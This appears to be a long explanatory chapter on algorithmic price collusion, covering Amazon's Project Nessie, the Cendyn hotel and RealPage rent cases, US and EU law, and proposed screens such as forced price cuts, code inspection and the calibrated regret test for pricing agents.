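### Amazon's Project Nessie

The American Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleges that Amazon used an algorithm called Project Nessie to reduce the risk of raising prices first. It predicted whether the online store with the lowest price for a product would follow if Amazon raised its price. Amazon then allegedly raised prices where rivals were likely to follow and kept them high after the rivals did. *Sealed Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss & Plaintiffs' Motion to Bifurcate* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington,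 describes these allegations.

Such predictions can be valuable even if they are often wrong. In the two-seller market, a seller that raises its price from 11 to 20 loses 50 if its rival doesn't change its price for a week, and gains 450 a week once the rival matches. Even if both sellers kept the high price for only one week, the attempt would be profitable on average if the chance of a match was above one in nine. A retailer with millions of products can also choose those where rivals are most likely to match.

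The FTC alleges that Amazon began using Nessie in 2014 and switched it on and off at least eight times between 2015 and 2019. Amazon turned it off during its annual Prime Day sale and the winter holidays, when the press and shoppers were paying more attention. Afterwards Amazon ran it more widely to make up for the pause, according to the complaint as Insurance Journal (2023) reported it. In April 2018 alone, Nessie set the prices of more than 8 million items that customers bought, totalling almost $194 million. Fortune (2023) reported that the FTC puts the excess profit at more than $1 billion.

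Amazon paused Nessie in 2019. The FTC attributes the pause to regulatory scrutiny and says that a senior executive asked in January 2022 about turning it back on. But Amazon spokesman Tim Doyle said in Search Engine Land's *Amazon’s ‘secret ad pricing scheme’ revealed in previously redacted documents* that Nessie was meant to stop Amazon's price matching from driving prices down to unsustainable levels. He said it ran for a few years on some products, didn't work as intended and was scrapped.

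Amazon also argued that it had set its own prices alone and that rivals' uncoordinated responses could not make this unlawful. Parallel pricing without an agreement is generally legal in the United States. But the FTC brought the Nessie claim under a law against "unfair methods of competition", which covers some conduct that ordinary competition law does not. In September 2024 Judge John Chun let the claim proceed. He held that parallel pricing could be unfair if there was evidence of an anticompetitive purpose, and that the FTC had alleged enough to suggest one. At that stage he had to assume the allegations were true, so the decision does not establish what Nessie did or whether it was unlawful.

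The wider case against Amazon, which includes the Nessie claim, is due to go to trial without a jury on March 29, 2027. Rhodes (2026) reports in *Price Fixing* that the two sides answered each other's final pretrial motions on November 25, 2026, and that replies are due on December 23. The trial date could still change. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute over whether to postpone it, after a California judge called the January start of another case against Amazon unrealistic.

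### What a cycle detector can find

Regulators with daily prices from thousands of stations need a program to find the cycles. *Detecting Edgeworth Cycles* (Holt, Igami and Scheidegger, 2024) compares four existing methods with six new ones. It uses station-level prices from Western Australia, New South Wales and Germany, where Assad and colleagues had studied pricing software, and checks the results against people's classifications of the same data.

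The simplest methods detect a cycle from its many small price cuts and few large rises. In a standard Perth week, the price rises once by 12 cents and falls six times by 2 cents, so the average daily change is zero but the median is −2 cents. A clearly negative median suggests a cycle. Byrne and de Roos instead counted a station as cycling if its price jumped by at least 6 cents at least 15 times in a year. The Perth pattern produces about 52 such jumps a year.

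Spectral methods break a series of prices into waves of different lengths and check whether one of them, such as a seven-day wave, dominates. They can find a rhythm without a threshold in cents, but the strength of a wave is the same whether prices jump and then fall slowly or rise slowly and then drop. Machine-learning methods can pick up less regular patterns because they learn from examples, but people must label those examples first.

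Most of the methods were accurate in the two Australian states, but only a few could detect the subtler German cycles. Stations with cycles could appear to have higher or lower markups than stations without them, depending on which method Holt and colleagues used. A researcher could therefore conclude from the same prices that cycles are a warning sign or that they are good for drivers.

Competitive undercutting and coordinated pricing both produce a sawtooth pattern, so even a perfect detector of that pattern could not distinguish them. Perth had price cycles before and after 2009, but in the earlier period prices usually fell close to cost before they jumped. An investigator could look for more specific signs of coordination, such as a fixed day for price jumps, identical cuts and a healthy margin at the bottom of the cycle. These signs would have identified the change in Perth, but in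 Melbourne they would have wrongly suggested less coordination, because the fixed day disappeared and the lowest prices ended up near cost while average margins rose by about 30%.

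## Hotels that share one pricing program: where the law draws the line

The petrol retailers in Perth all came to raise their prices on Thursdays, but nobody has shown that they agreed to do so. In American antitrust (competition) law, much depends on whether rivals agreed, which is harder to tell when they share pricing software. Hotels that take their room rates from one program may never discuss prices, yet the program could coordinate those rates as well as a meeting would. Two federal appeals courts have ruled on lawsuits over casino hotels that used the same software. One upheld the dismissal of the guests' lawsuit in August 2025, and the other let a similar lawsuit go ahead in July 2026.

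### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits any contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. Since every contract restrains trade to some degree, the Supreme Court limited the section to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must therefore show that the defendants made an agreement and that it was unreasonable. Courts usually judge whether an agreement is unreasonable by weighing its harm to competition against its benefits, a method called the rule of reason. But they treat agreements between competitors to fix prices or divide markets as illegal in themselves, without examining their effects.

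Price-fixing cases therefore depend mainly on whether the rivals agreed. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, describes an agreement as a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". Conspirators seldom leave direct evidence of an agreement, so plaintiffs may rely on circumstantial evidence alone.

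Parallel prices are not enough to prove an agreement, because they can have innocent explanations. If the unit cost in the two-seller market rises from 10 to 12, the competitive price rises from 11 to 13 for both sellers. Even if both sellers deliberately stay at 20 because each expects the other to retaliate against a cut, they have not made an agreement in the legal sense. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism, which is much the same as tacit collusion.

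Plaintiffs need further evidence, which courts call plus factors. The Third Circuit recognises at least three types: a motive to conspire, conduct against the defendant's own interests, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as rivals exchanging assurances. The first two prove little in a market with few sellers. Both sellers charging 20 have a motive to keep the price there, and each passes up the short-term gain from undercutting the other, but the threat of a price war explains their restraint without any agreement.

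A hub-and-spoke conspiracy is an agreement among competitors (the rim) formed through a common supplier or agent (the hub). Separate contracts between each competitor and the hub (the spokes) do not by themselves establish that agreement. Suppose both sellers in the two-seller market license the same pricing program. If the program maximises each seller's own profit for the week, it will recommend a price of 19 to a seller whose rival charges 20. If it maximises their joint profit, it will recommend that both stay at 20. The licences could be identical in both cases. To prove a conspiracy, a plaintiff would have to show that the sellers had committed to each other, as well as to the software company, to follow the recommendations.

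### What the Atlantic City guests allege

In *Cornish-Adebiyi*, hotel guests sued Cendyn, which owns the Rainmaker pricing software, and the operators of several Atlantic City casino hotels, including Caesars, Harrah's, Tropicana, Borgata and Hard Rock. The guests allege that the hotels used Rainmaker to fix room prices, starting in June 2018 or earlier. They have not yet had to prove this, because a court considering a request to dismiss a case at this stage assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides only whether they make an illegal agreement plausible.

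According to the complaint, Rainmaker connects directly to each hotel's systems and continuously receives its current room prices and occupancy, which are not public. It analyses them together with the same data from competing hotels and other information about supply and demand. Several times a day, it generates an "optimal" rate for each hotel and uploads it automatically.

Both sides accept that a hotel can change the recommended rate. The guests say Cendyn discourages this by requiring special permission, reserved for times of "need and extreme circumstances", and by scoring each hotel on how often it overrides the software. They also say the hotels accept 90% of the recommendations. That figure comes from Cendyn, so it may be partly a sales claim, and it covers Cendyn's clients generally.

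Room rates then rose while occupancy fell. Between 2017 and 2019, the hotels' combined occupancy allegedly fell 8% and their room revenue rose about 22%. In 2022 they rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them, which implies about 19% more revenue. Inflation could account for a good part of the later increase, since the US consumer price index rose about 14% over those three years. Hard Rock, which opened in 2018, was an exception. Its prices showed no clear trend, and its occupancy mostly rose.

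Empty rooms are particularly expensive for a casino hotel, because guests also gamble. Suppose a casino hotel with 1,000 rooms fills 800 of them at $200 a night and would fill 900 at $180. Before cleaning costs, an ordinary hotel would gain only $2,000 a night from the lower price. If each occupied room also brings in $100 of casino profit, the gain is $12,000. The guests say Atlantic City's hotels traditionally kept rooms cheap for this reason, and that a hotel acting alone would have little reason to hold rates up as occupancy fell.

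### Why the appeals court revived the case

The federal trial court in New Jersey dismissed the case in September 2024 because it found no agreement among the hotels themselves. In its view, the guests had shown only that each hotel knowingly used the same product. The Third Circuit disagreed with each of the trial court's main reasons.

The trial court noted that the hotels adopted the software at different times over 14 years, which did not look like parallel conduct. The Third Circuit replied that the relevant conduct was their continuous use of the software from 2018 and the parallel movement of prices and occupancy. When each hotel signed up might not matter, because the software could have become able to coordinate them later, as it improved and more competitors supplied data.

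The trial court also thought the guests had failed to explain how Rainmaker pooled or exchanged the hotels' data. The appeals judges found enough in the complaint to make an exchange plausible. They pointed out that the guests could hardly describe how proprietary software worked before discovery, when each side can demand documents from the other.

Finally, the trial court gave weight to the hotels' power to set their own prices. The Third Circuit cited an old rule that competitors who agree on prices are fixing them, even if they do not always charge the agreed prices. It added that the case might fail if the hotels had routinely departed from the recommendations, but they allegedly accepted 90% of them.

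The judges found plus factors of all three types. Years of debt and weak income after the 2008 recession gave the hotels a motive. They allegedly acted against their own interests by not cutting rates. As signs of a traditional conspiracy, the guests alleged that each hotel knew its rivals were supplying private data and receiving recommendations based on everyone's data. They also alleged that a former Cendyn vice-president had urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom", and that Cendyn had led industry discussions about avoiding price wars.

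The court went further on the high room rates than its own reasoning seems to justify. It wrote that it could "think of no other explanation" than collusion for hotels keeping rates up, confident that rivals would not undercut them. Fear of retaliation is another explanation, and the court had acknowledged earlier in the same opinion that sellers in concentrated markets may hold back for this reason. In the example above, the hotel that cut its rate to $180 would lose $10,400 a night if rivals matched the cut and it filled only 820 rooms. The alleged exchange of private data is stronger evidence of an agreement, because a hotel would have good reason to hide that information from a competitor.

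The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research organisation, warned the court against making it illegal for an industry to share software, and asked whether petrol stations would break the law by using spreadsheets with the same pricing formulas. The judges took the warning seriously but thought the comparison didn't apply, because Rainmaker allegedly acted as a single decision-maker for most of the market. They borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission. Under that test, if "a guy named Bob" may not collect every competitor's confidential pricing plans and tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably may not do that either.

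According to *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, this was the first federal appeals court to let a claim of algorithmic price-fixing survive a motion to dismiss. The judges stressed that they were making no assumptions about how Cendyn's software works and that the guests will face a higher burden at the next stage.

### The same software in Las Vegas

The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for much of the western United States, had considered the same software in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, decided in August 2025. Guests of hotels on the Las Vegas Strip originally claimed that the hotels had agreed with one another to follow Cendyn's recommendations, and that the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn had together raised prices. A trial court rejected both claims, and on appeal the guests dropped the claim of an agreement among the hotels.

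The Ninth Circuit then had only the licences to consider. It saw them as ordinary service contracts that did not stop any hotel from setting its own prices. It compared Cendyn to a market research firm that tells every hotel that guests like to sleep late. Several hotels might respond by selling a later check-out time, but they would still compete for guests. Higher prices after the hotels adopted the software did not show that the licences had restrained competition.

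| | Las Vegas | Atlantic City |
|---|---|---|
| Claim on appeal | Separate licences with Cendyn raised prices | The hotels agreed with one another through Cendyn |
| Rivals' private data | No allegation that the software shared or pooled it | Allegedly used in each hotel's recommendations |
| Recommendations accepted | 90%, according to Cendyn's marketing | 90%, according to Cendyn |
| Overriding the software | Needed permission | Needed permission, and Cendyn allegedly scored hotels on it |
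| Adoption | From 2004 to about 2014 | From 2004 to 2018 |
| Result | Dismissal upheld | Dismissal reversed |

The two rulings do not conflict on the law. The Ninth Circuit wrote that competing hotels would "undoubtedly" break the law if they agreed to follow a third party's pricing recommendations, even non-binding ones. It also noted that its analysis might change if Cendyn had shared hotels' confidential information. Arnold & Porter also conclude that the decisions are largely reconcilable, citing differences in the claim on appeal, the use of private data and the hotels' adherence to the recommendations. The difference in adherence is weaker than it seems, because both groups of guests cited the 90% figure.

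The courts interpreted similar facts differently. The Ninth Circuit suggested that hotels might accept most recommendations because they trust them or find them convenient, while the Third Circuit took a high acceptance rate as a sign of agreement. The Ninth Circuit also saw nothing anticompetitive in a hotel accepting lower occupancy for higher profit, but the Third Circuit found that choice suspicious, at least for casino hotels.

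The New Jersey trial court had relied on the Las Vegas trial court's finding that there was no rim. The Third Circuit rejected that reasoning, but the Ninth Circuit never reviewed it. A real conflict between the circuits could therefore still arise if a hub-and-spoke claim reaches the Ninth Circuit. The Supreme Court declined to hear *Gibson* in April 2026, but the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher thinks the Third Circuit's later ruling may prompt the Court to take up the issue (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026, *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*).

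Discovery could show whether Rainmaker combines rivals' data. If it showed that the program never used one hotel's private data to advise another, the Atlantic City guests would lose their best evidence of an agreement.

### RealPage and apartment rents

The largest American cases on shared pricing software concern rents. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Renters and the federal government accused it of using competing landlords' private data to push their rents in the same direction. Their theory is close to the one in the Atlantic City hotel case.

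The federal government sued RealPage in August 2024 and announced a settlement in November 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the settlement bars RealPage's software from using competitively sensitive information to set rents and ends practices that align prices among competing landlords. It does not set a maximum rent. RealPage settled without a trial and, under the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), without admitting anything. A judge approved the settlement in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reports in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*.

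Renters had also brought a class action against RealPage and dozens of landlords. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that a federal court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million. Because of those settlements, the attorneys general of four states and the District of Columbia may still seek fines and court orders but not compensation for residents, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*. A separate group of states disputes RealPage's argument that the federal settlement makes their claims pointless. Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that a judge has cancelled the March 2027 jury trial date in the District of Columbia's own case.

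Settlements do not establish whether the defendants broke the law or how much of the increase in rents came from the software. Measuring that share would require comparing actual rents with what landlords would have charged without the software.

### New laws in California and New York

Two states changed their laws in October 2025 to address shared pricing software. California's Assembly Bill 325 defines a "common pricing algorithm" as a method, used by two or more people, that draws on competitors' data to recommend or influence prices. The law prohibits using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing others into adopting the price it recommends. Plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action, which makes it easier for a case like the hotel guests' to reach discovery in a California court.

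New York's law applies only to residential rents. It prohibits landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the recommendation of software that gathers and analyses data from several landlords. It also prohibits companies from using such software to help landlords avoid competing with one another. Under this law, how the software works matters more than what the landlords said to each other.

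Both laws target shared tools, so they probably would not cover two sellers that each train their own program on their own sales, with no common supplier.

### Concerted practices in Europe

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits concerted practices as well as full agreements. In a 1972 case about dye manufacturers, the European Court of Justice defined a concerted practice as coordination between firms that falls short of an agreement but "knowingly substitutes practical cooperation between them for the risks of competition". Firms may still watch their rivals and adapt to what they see, but they break the law if some form of contact removes their uncertainty about what a rival will do and they act on what they learned.

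The court applied this idea to a shared computer system in *Eturas* (2016). Lithuanian travel agencies sold holidays through one booking system. Its administrator sent them a message saying it would cap online discounts at 3%. The court held that national judges could presume that an agency took part in a concerted practice if it knew about the message. An agency could rebut the presumption by publicly objecting, reporting the cap to the authorities or showing that it had regularly given larger discounts. An agency could therefore be liable without replying to the administrator or contacting a rival.

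Article 102 might reach firms that have had no contact at all. It prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, which several firms can hold together. In guidelines published in September 2026, the European Commission (2026) confirms that such collective dominance can arise from tacit coordination, without an agreement or any structural link between the firms. It sets out four factors:

- The firms can reach a common understanding of how to coordinate.
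- They can see whether the others are keeping to it.
- A credible deterrent discourages them from departing from it.
- Outside competitors and customers cannot disrupt the arrangement.

The Commission expects algorithms to help with the first two. Firms with different costs or market shares usually find it harder to coordinate, but algorithms from online platforms or other third parties may help them do so. Algorithms may also make it easier for firms to observe each other's conduct in markets that would otherwise be less transparent. The Commission writes in a footnote that the growing use of algorithms may lead to more findings of collective dominance.

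The third factor resembles the permanent threat in the two-seller market, because the prospect of a return to normal competition can be enough of a deterrent. Investigators do not have to prove that anyone retaliated, only that the deterrent is credible. That could be hard to show for Q-learning programs, which may deter only the simplest price cuts.

Holding a dominant position is lawful, so Article 102 does not ban tacit collusion in general. The Commission would still have to identify an abuse, and it acknowledges that it has seldom enforced the article against firms whose dominance rests on tacit coordination. The guidelines deal mainly with conduct that excludes competitors, not with prices that are simply too high. They bind only the Commission, though national courts and authorities may follow them, according to the Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority's *The Commission published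 guidelines on the assessment of abuse*.

### Programs that learn high prices on their own

None of the American cases about hotels and rents involves the situation in the laboratory experiments, where separate programs reached high prices without a common supplier, private data or messages. The usual view is that section 1 does not cover this, because the firms have made no agreement. If two managers may lawfully keep prices high by watching each other, two programs that do the same without their owners' knowledge seem even further from a conspiracy.

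The ban on unfair methods of competition, which is the basis for the claim about Amazon's Project Nessie, might not cover a firm whose program drifted into high prices while optimising for profit either, because the firm might have no anticompetitive purpose.

Sethi argues in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (2026) that section 1 can cover these programs after all. Sethi begins with two practical reasons why ordinary tacit collusion is lawful, even though it harms buyers as much as an express agreement does. Courts cannot reliably tell coordinated prices from independent responses to the same market conditions. They also have no good remedy, since they would have to regulate prices themselves or stop firms from publishing them, and either could do more harm than good.

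Sethi thinks algorithms remove both obstacles. Experts can examine a program's code or run it in a simulated market to see whether it rewards high prices and punishes low ones. A court can then order a firm to stop using that program, and the firm can still use another and choose its own prices. On this view, lawful tacit collusion becomes an unlawful "tacit agreement" when a firm adopts a program that produces collusion and that it could have avoided using. For software from a common supplier, Sethi suggests testing whether subscribers' prices rise as more competitors subscribe. The study of German petrol stations found a similar pattern, though the researchers could not tell whether the stations shared a supplier.

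Evidence from simulations suggests that the proof is less straightforward than Sethi suggests. Trained programs can price very differently against a new rival, so a test's result could depend on which rival the examiner chose. With language models, the result could also depend on how the instructions are worded, and their strategy is not written out in code. Proposed audits and certification schemes would have to deal with these problems.

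No appeals court has decided whether separate pricing programs can form an agreement by learning from each other's prices. Sethi argues that an unlawful agreement does not require joint decision-making, private information or shared intent. In July 2026 the Third Circuit took a broad view of how software can help rivals collude, but it still described an agreement as a conscious commitment to a common scheme. Sethi reads *Gibson* as a ruling that competitors who subscribe to one pricing service are engaged only in conscious parallelism. The Ninth Circuit, however, assumed that the hotels had no agreement because the guests had dropped that claim. Holding the owners of separate programs liable under section 1 would take a new statute or a court willing to look past the usual definition of an agreement.

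Some critics worry more that the law will reach too far. ICLE's *Amicus Brief* in the Las Vegas case warns against exposing companies to liability for "rational and efficient economic behavior". Raising prices when demand is strong is rational, and so is declining to start a price war that nobody would win. A law that banned supracompetitive prices would also require courts to know the competitive price. Suppose a court believes that costs in the two-seller market are 10, when they have risen to 12. It would put the competitive price at 11 and penalise sellers who charge 13, even though they are competing as hard as they can.

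Sethi's proposal avoids part of this problem by targeting how a program responds to rivals instead of the price it charges. But an examiner looking for reward and punishment would find nothing to prohibit in programs that overcharge by mistake, such as those in *The Illusion of Collusion*.

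## Tests for collusion among pricing agents

An investigator who suspects pricing agents of colluding may have only the prices they charged as evidence. With legal powers or the sellers' cooperation, the investigator could also experiment on the agents, read their code or examine the sellers' records. Researchers have proposed tests that use each kind of evidence. All of these tests are screens, which flag cases for investigation but do not prove a violation. In an American court, a suspicious result could at most be one of the plus factors offered as circumstantial evidence of an agreement.

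### Margins and stable prices

The simplest screen compares sellers' margins with those that competition would produce. In a real market, an authority has to estimate the competitive margin, and an unnoticed change in costs can cause a false alarm. In the two-seller market, an authority that missed a rise in the unit cost from 10 to 12 would mistake the new competitive price of 13 for an overcharge. It would calculate each seller's profit as 150 instead of 50 and the profit-gain index as 0.22 instead of 0.

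A change in demand can be just as misleading. Suppose each seller can make at most 100 units a week, and a festival doubles the number of buyers to 200. Both sellers can now charge 20 and sell everything they make, so cutting the price would lose them money. The competitive price that week is 20, which is what a cartel would charge in an ordinary week. For the same reason, prices that rise together are weak evidence of collusion. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of hotels in a business district, which all know that demand is higher on weekdays.

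Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, suggest comparing markets to see whether margins rise with concentration, but competition can produce that pattern too. In their simulated market, where the unit cost is 1, the competitive price is about 1.47 with two sellers and 1.37 with three. They also warn that market data may not reveal which agent caused an anomaly.

Unusually stable prices are another warning sign. Competing sellers have to raise their prices when costs rise, but sellers colluding at a price of 20 have no reason to change theirs. In *By Fair Means or Foul*, Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues (2024) applied a stability rule to a simulated market with a competitive price of 1.01 and a monopoly price of 1.50. A suspect phase began when the standard deviation of the average price fell below 0.01, if it then stayed below that level until the end of the run and for more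 than 100 episodes. Each episode had 365 pricing decisions. They wanted to date the collusion because programs leave no single act, such as a meeting, for lawyers to point to.

The rule cannot identify collusion by itself, because competing sellers with steady costs would also trigger it. It would miss high prices that move in cycles, as they did in Perth and among many Q-learners. A cycle detector would find these cycles but would not show whether they are competitive.

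### Forcing a price cut

An investigator who can run the agents can repeat the experiment by Calvano and colleagues, who made one agent cut its price and watched how its rival responded. The audit should measure how far the rival's price falls, how long it stays down and whether the cut was profitable overall. In the two-seller market, if the rival responded to a cut from 20 to 19 by charging 11 for a single week, the seller that made the cut would lose more than it had gained. If the rival kept charging 20, the cut would be profitable and go unpunished.

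Earlier experiments suggest some controls. The auditor should force a price rise as well as a price cut, because most of the Q-learners that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested cut their prices after either one. Longer deviations are worth trying, since those programs deterred a one-period cut but not the most profitable plan for deviating. The auditor should also vary the rival, because programs can price very differently against one they have not faced before.

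The biggest weakness of testing for punishment is that high prices often persist without it. Only one of the nine instructed but untrained language models in Tran and Yu's experiment punished a deviation. Schlechtinger and colleagues found that prices stayed high even when agents could see only their own prices and so had no direct way to notice a rival's price cut.

A test on simulated inputs also covers only the situations that the examiner thinks of. Hartline and colleagues note that a pricing program may take in far more combinations of data than anyone could try. They cite the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who observed that testing can reveal a program's bugs but never prove that it has none. A program might also behave differently during a test, as Volkswagen's cars did when their software detected an emissions test.

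### Looking for prohibited properties in the code

In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018), the economist Joseph Harrington proposed that the law prohibit pricing algorithms with certain properties. Courts can inspect a program directly, unlike a manager's thoughts. Under this proposal, examiners would read the code or run the program on simulated inputs to check for a prohibited property.

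Harrington, like most economists, treats reward and punishment as essential to collusion, so a built-in threat is an obvious property to prohibit. Some threats would be easy to find. The rule from the two-seller market, to charge 20 until anyone charges less and 11 from then on, takes only a few lines of code. But competitive programs also respond to price cuts. If a rival drops to 19 and seems likely to stay there, the most profitable reply is 18, which earns 800, while a reply of 11 would earn only 100. An examiner could therefore look for replies that give up profit to hurt the rival.

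Part of the check could be automated. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, 2025) describe a system in which the regulator writes a formal specification and each seller submits a machine-checkable proof that its program meets the specification. They compare a fixed list of forbidden properties to the outright ban on price-fixing in American law. Judging a program's code in the context of its market would be closer to the rule of reason.

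Reading code is expensive, could expose trade secrets, and may reveal little. The code of a Q-learning program consists mainly of its updating formula, which is the same whether the program ends up charging 11 or 20. Its strategy is in the values it has learned. Neural networks are even harder to interpret, because their strategies are spread across a very large number of parameters.

### The regret test

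Hartline and colleagues proposed a test that measures a seller's regret, which is how much more it could have earned by charging different prices while its rivals' prices stayed the same. The test requires neither the code nor an explanation of why prices are high. If both sellers in the two-seller market charge 20, each earns 500. Either could have earned 900 by charging 19 while the other stayed at 20, so each seller's regret is 400 per round. If both charge 11, neither could have earned more at another price, so regret is zero.

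The calculation leaves out retaliation. Even if a seller is right that charging 19 would start a price war, the test still counts the 400 it gave up, so it detects collusion that rests on threats. It also detects sellers that overcharge by mistake, such as those in *The Illusion of Collusion*, because they pass up the same profit.

The exact measure, called calibrated regret, is

R = max over σ of (1/T) Σ [(σ(p_t) − c) · x_t(σ(p_t)) − (p_t − c) · x_t(p_t)],

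where T is the number of rounds, p_t is the price charged in round t, c is the unit cost and x_t(p) is the quantity the seller would have sold at price p in that round. The rule σ assigns a replacement to each price the seller used, such as "whenever you charged 20, charge 19 instead". Regret is the average gain from the best such rule.

A weaker measure, which compares the seller's earnings with those from the best single fixed price, can miss collusion. Suppose buyers value the good at only 14 in half the weeks, and one seller knows in advance which weeks these are. Its rival always charges 20. The informed seller charges 14 in the poor weeks and earns 400, and matches the rival's 20 in the good weeks and earns 500, for an average of 450. The best fixed price, 19, would have earned 900 in good weeks and nothing in poor ones, which also averages 450, so regret against a fixed price is zero.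 But replacing 20 with 19 and still charging 14 in the poor weeks would have raised the average by 200, and calibrated regret includes that gain.

Hartline and colleagues (2025) show that the weaker measure, regret against a fixed price, can fail even when no seller has private information. One seller can lead a common type of learning algorithm to charge high prices in a substantial share of rounds, while neither seller has any long-run regret by this measure.

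### From sales records to a pass or fail

For each round, the seller must record the probability its program gave to each price, the price the program drew and the quantity sold. The auditor also needs a plausible range for the seller's unit cost, but not the rivals' prices or the demand formula.

The records show what the seller sold at the price it charged, not what it would have sold at others. The test fills this gap with the estimate

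x̂_t(p) = x_t(p) / π_t(p) if p was the price charged, and 0 otherwise,

where π_t(p) is the probability the program gave to that price. Suppose a seller charges 20 with probability 0.9 and 19 with probability 0.1, while its rival stays at 20. Whenever it draws 19, it sells 100 units, which the estimate counts as 1,000. In the other rounds the estimate for 19 is zero, so it averages 100, the correct figure. Replacing 20 with 19 would gain 400 in nine rounds out of ten, so regret is 360.

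The 2024 version of the test works only if the program gives every price some probability in every round. With 11 possible prices and a minimum of 1% for each, the program must choose at random in 11% of rounds. The 2025 version drops this requirement. For a price the program could not have drawn, it pessimistically assumes that the seller would have sold as much as at the next lower price in use, or to every buyer if no lower price was in use. Demand does not rise with price, so the seller could not have sold more than this.

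A competitive seller that always charges 11 would fail, because the test would assume that the seller could have sold its usual 50 units at 20 and earned 500 instead of 50. If the seller sometimes charges 12 and sells nothing, the test assumes that the seller would also sell nothing at any higher price. Charging 12 in a tenth of rounds lowers the seller's regret to 5.

For a given cost c, the estimated regret is

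R̂(c) = Σ_p max_q (1/T) Σ_t π_t(p) · [(q − c) · x̂_t(q) − (p − c) · x̂_t(p)],

which finds the best replacement q for each price p and adds up the gains. The auditor uses the cost within the plausible range that gives the lowest result. The seller passes if

R̂ + δ ≤ 2r,

where r is the level of regret the regulator is willing to accept and δ is a margin for error:

δ = (k · p_max / T) · √[2 ln(2k²/α) · Σ_t (1/m_t + 1)²].

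Here, k is the number of possible prices, p_max is the highest of them, α is the accepted chance of error, and m_t is the lowest probability given to any price the program might have charged in round t. Sales are measured as a share of all buyers.

With enough rounds, a seller whose pessimistic regret at its true cost is at most r passes with probability at least 1 − α. A seller whose pessimistic regret is at least 2r at every plausible cost fails, also with probability at least 1 − α. There is no guarantee for sellers between those levels.

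### What a pass is worth

A pass means that, for at least one plausible level of its costs, the seller could not have gained much by systematically replacing its prices with others. The result applies only to the period in the records, so a seller that chose between a collusive program and a competitive one by coin toss would pass if the competitive one ran.

The test avoids the false alarm in the festival example. A seller charging 20 that week earns 1,000 and would have earned 900 at 19, so it has no regret. But if the auditor accepts too high a cost, colluding sellers can pass. In the two-seller market, the gain from charging 19 instead of 20 is 900 − 50c, where c is the cost. This gain is 400 at the true cost of 10 and zero at an assumed cost of 18.

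Hartline and colleagues found the same problem in a 2025 simulation with two Q-learners, which usually settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65 when the competitive prices were 0.50 and 0.55. At its true cost of 0.1, the first seller had an estimated regret of 0.012, twice the limit in their example. At an assumed cost of 0.3, its estimated regret was 0.003, so it would pass. The researchers therefore recommend investigating which costs are reasonable, and suggest requiring outside suppliers' software to log the costs that sellers enter.

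The test also needs a very large amount of data. If the regulator sets r at 100 per round and α at 5%, the margin for error keeps the competitive seller that charges 11 in nine rounds out of ten and 12 in the rest from passing until it has about 26 million rounds of records. That is roughly 3,000 years of hourly prices, or ten months if the price changes every second. Hartline and colleagues accept that the test is better suited to online markets with very frequent transactions.

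Even then, two sellers could both charge 15 and pass, because their regret of 150 is below the limit of 200. Buyers would pay 400 a week more than at the competitive price. Halving r would lower the highest passing price to 13, but the competitive seller would need about four times as many records.

Hartline and colleagues want regulators to require every pricing algorithm to keep passing the test. Sellers that merely price badly would also fail, but the 2025 paper argues that this is acceptable because good algorithms are readily available and a profit-seeking firm has no reason to use a bad one. It is harder to decide whether the law should require firms to ignore how their rivals will respond. In a 1988 case, Judge Stephen Breyer doubted that a court could order this. The regret test in effect does so, because a seller that avoids cutting its price for fear of a price war counts as colluding.

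### High prices with no threats

The regret test examines one seller at a time. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, show that prices can be high even though one seller has no regret and neither is threatening the other. In their model, two sellers have no costs, the cheaper one gets all the buyers, and 1 is the most that buyers will pay. Competition would push the price close to zero. The construction works as follows:

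1. The first seller deploys a learning algorithm that guarantees no regret in the long run. It can be one that meets the calibrated standard.
2. The second seller chooses a fixed set of probabilities and uses it to draw a price in every round. It never reacts to its rival, so it cannot punish or reward anyone.
3. Because the probabilities never change, the first seller learns which price earns the most against them and charges it in almost every round.
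4. The second seller has chosen probabilities that make this price high.

Even a crude choice works, such as the second seller drawing its price uniformly between 0 and 1. The learner then wins the buyers at price p with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. Its best price is 0.5, which earns 0.25. The second seller earns 0.125, so buyers pay 0.375 on average.

The second seller can do better by randomizing its price so that it exceeds p with probability v/p, for every p between some number v and 1. The learner then earns p · v/p = v at any price in that range, and a small adjustment to the probabilities makes a price just below 1 the learner's best choice. The second seller usually undercuts that price and earns v · ln(1/v), which is highest when v is 1/e, or about 0.37. Each seller then earns 0.37, and buyers pay about 0.74 on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found the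 same figure numerically in markets with up to 200 possible prices.

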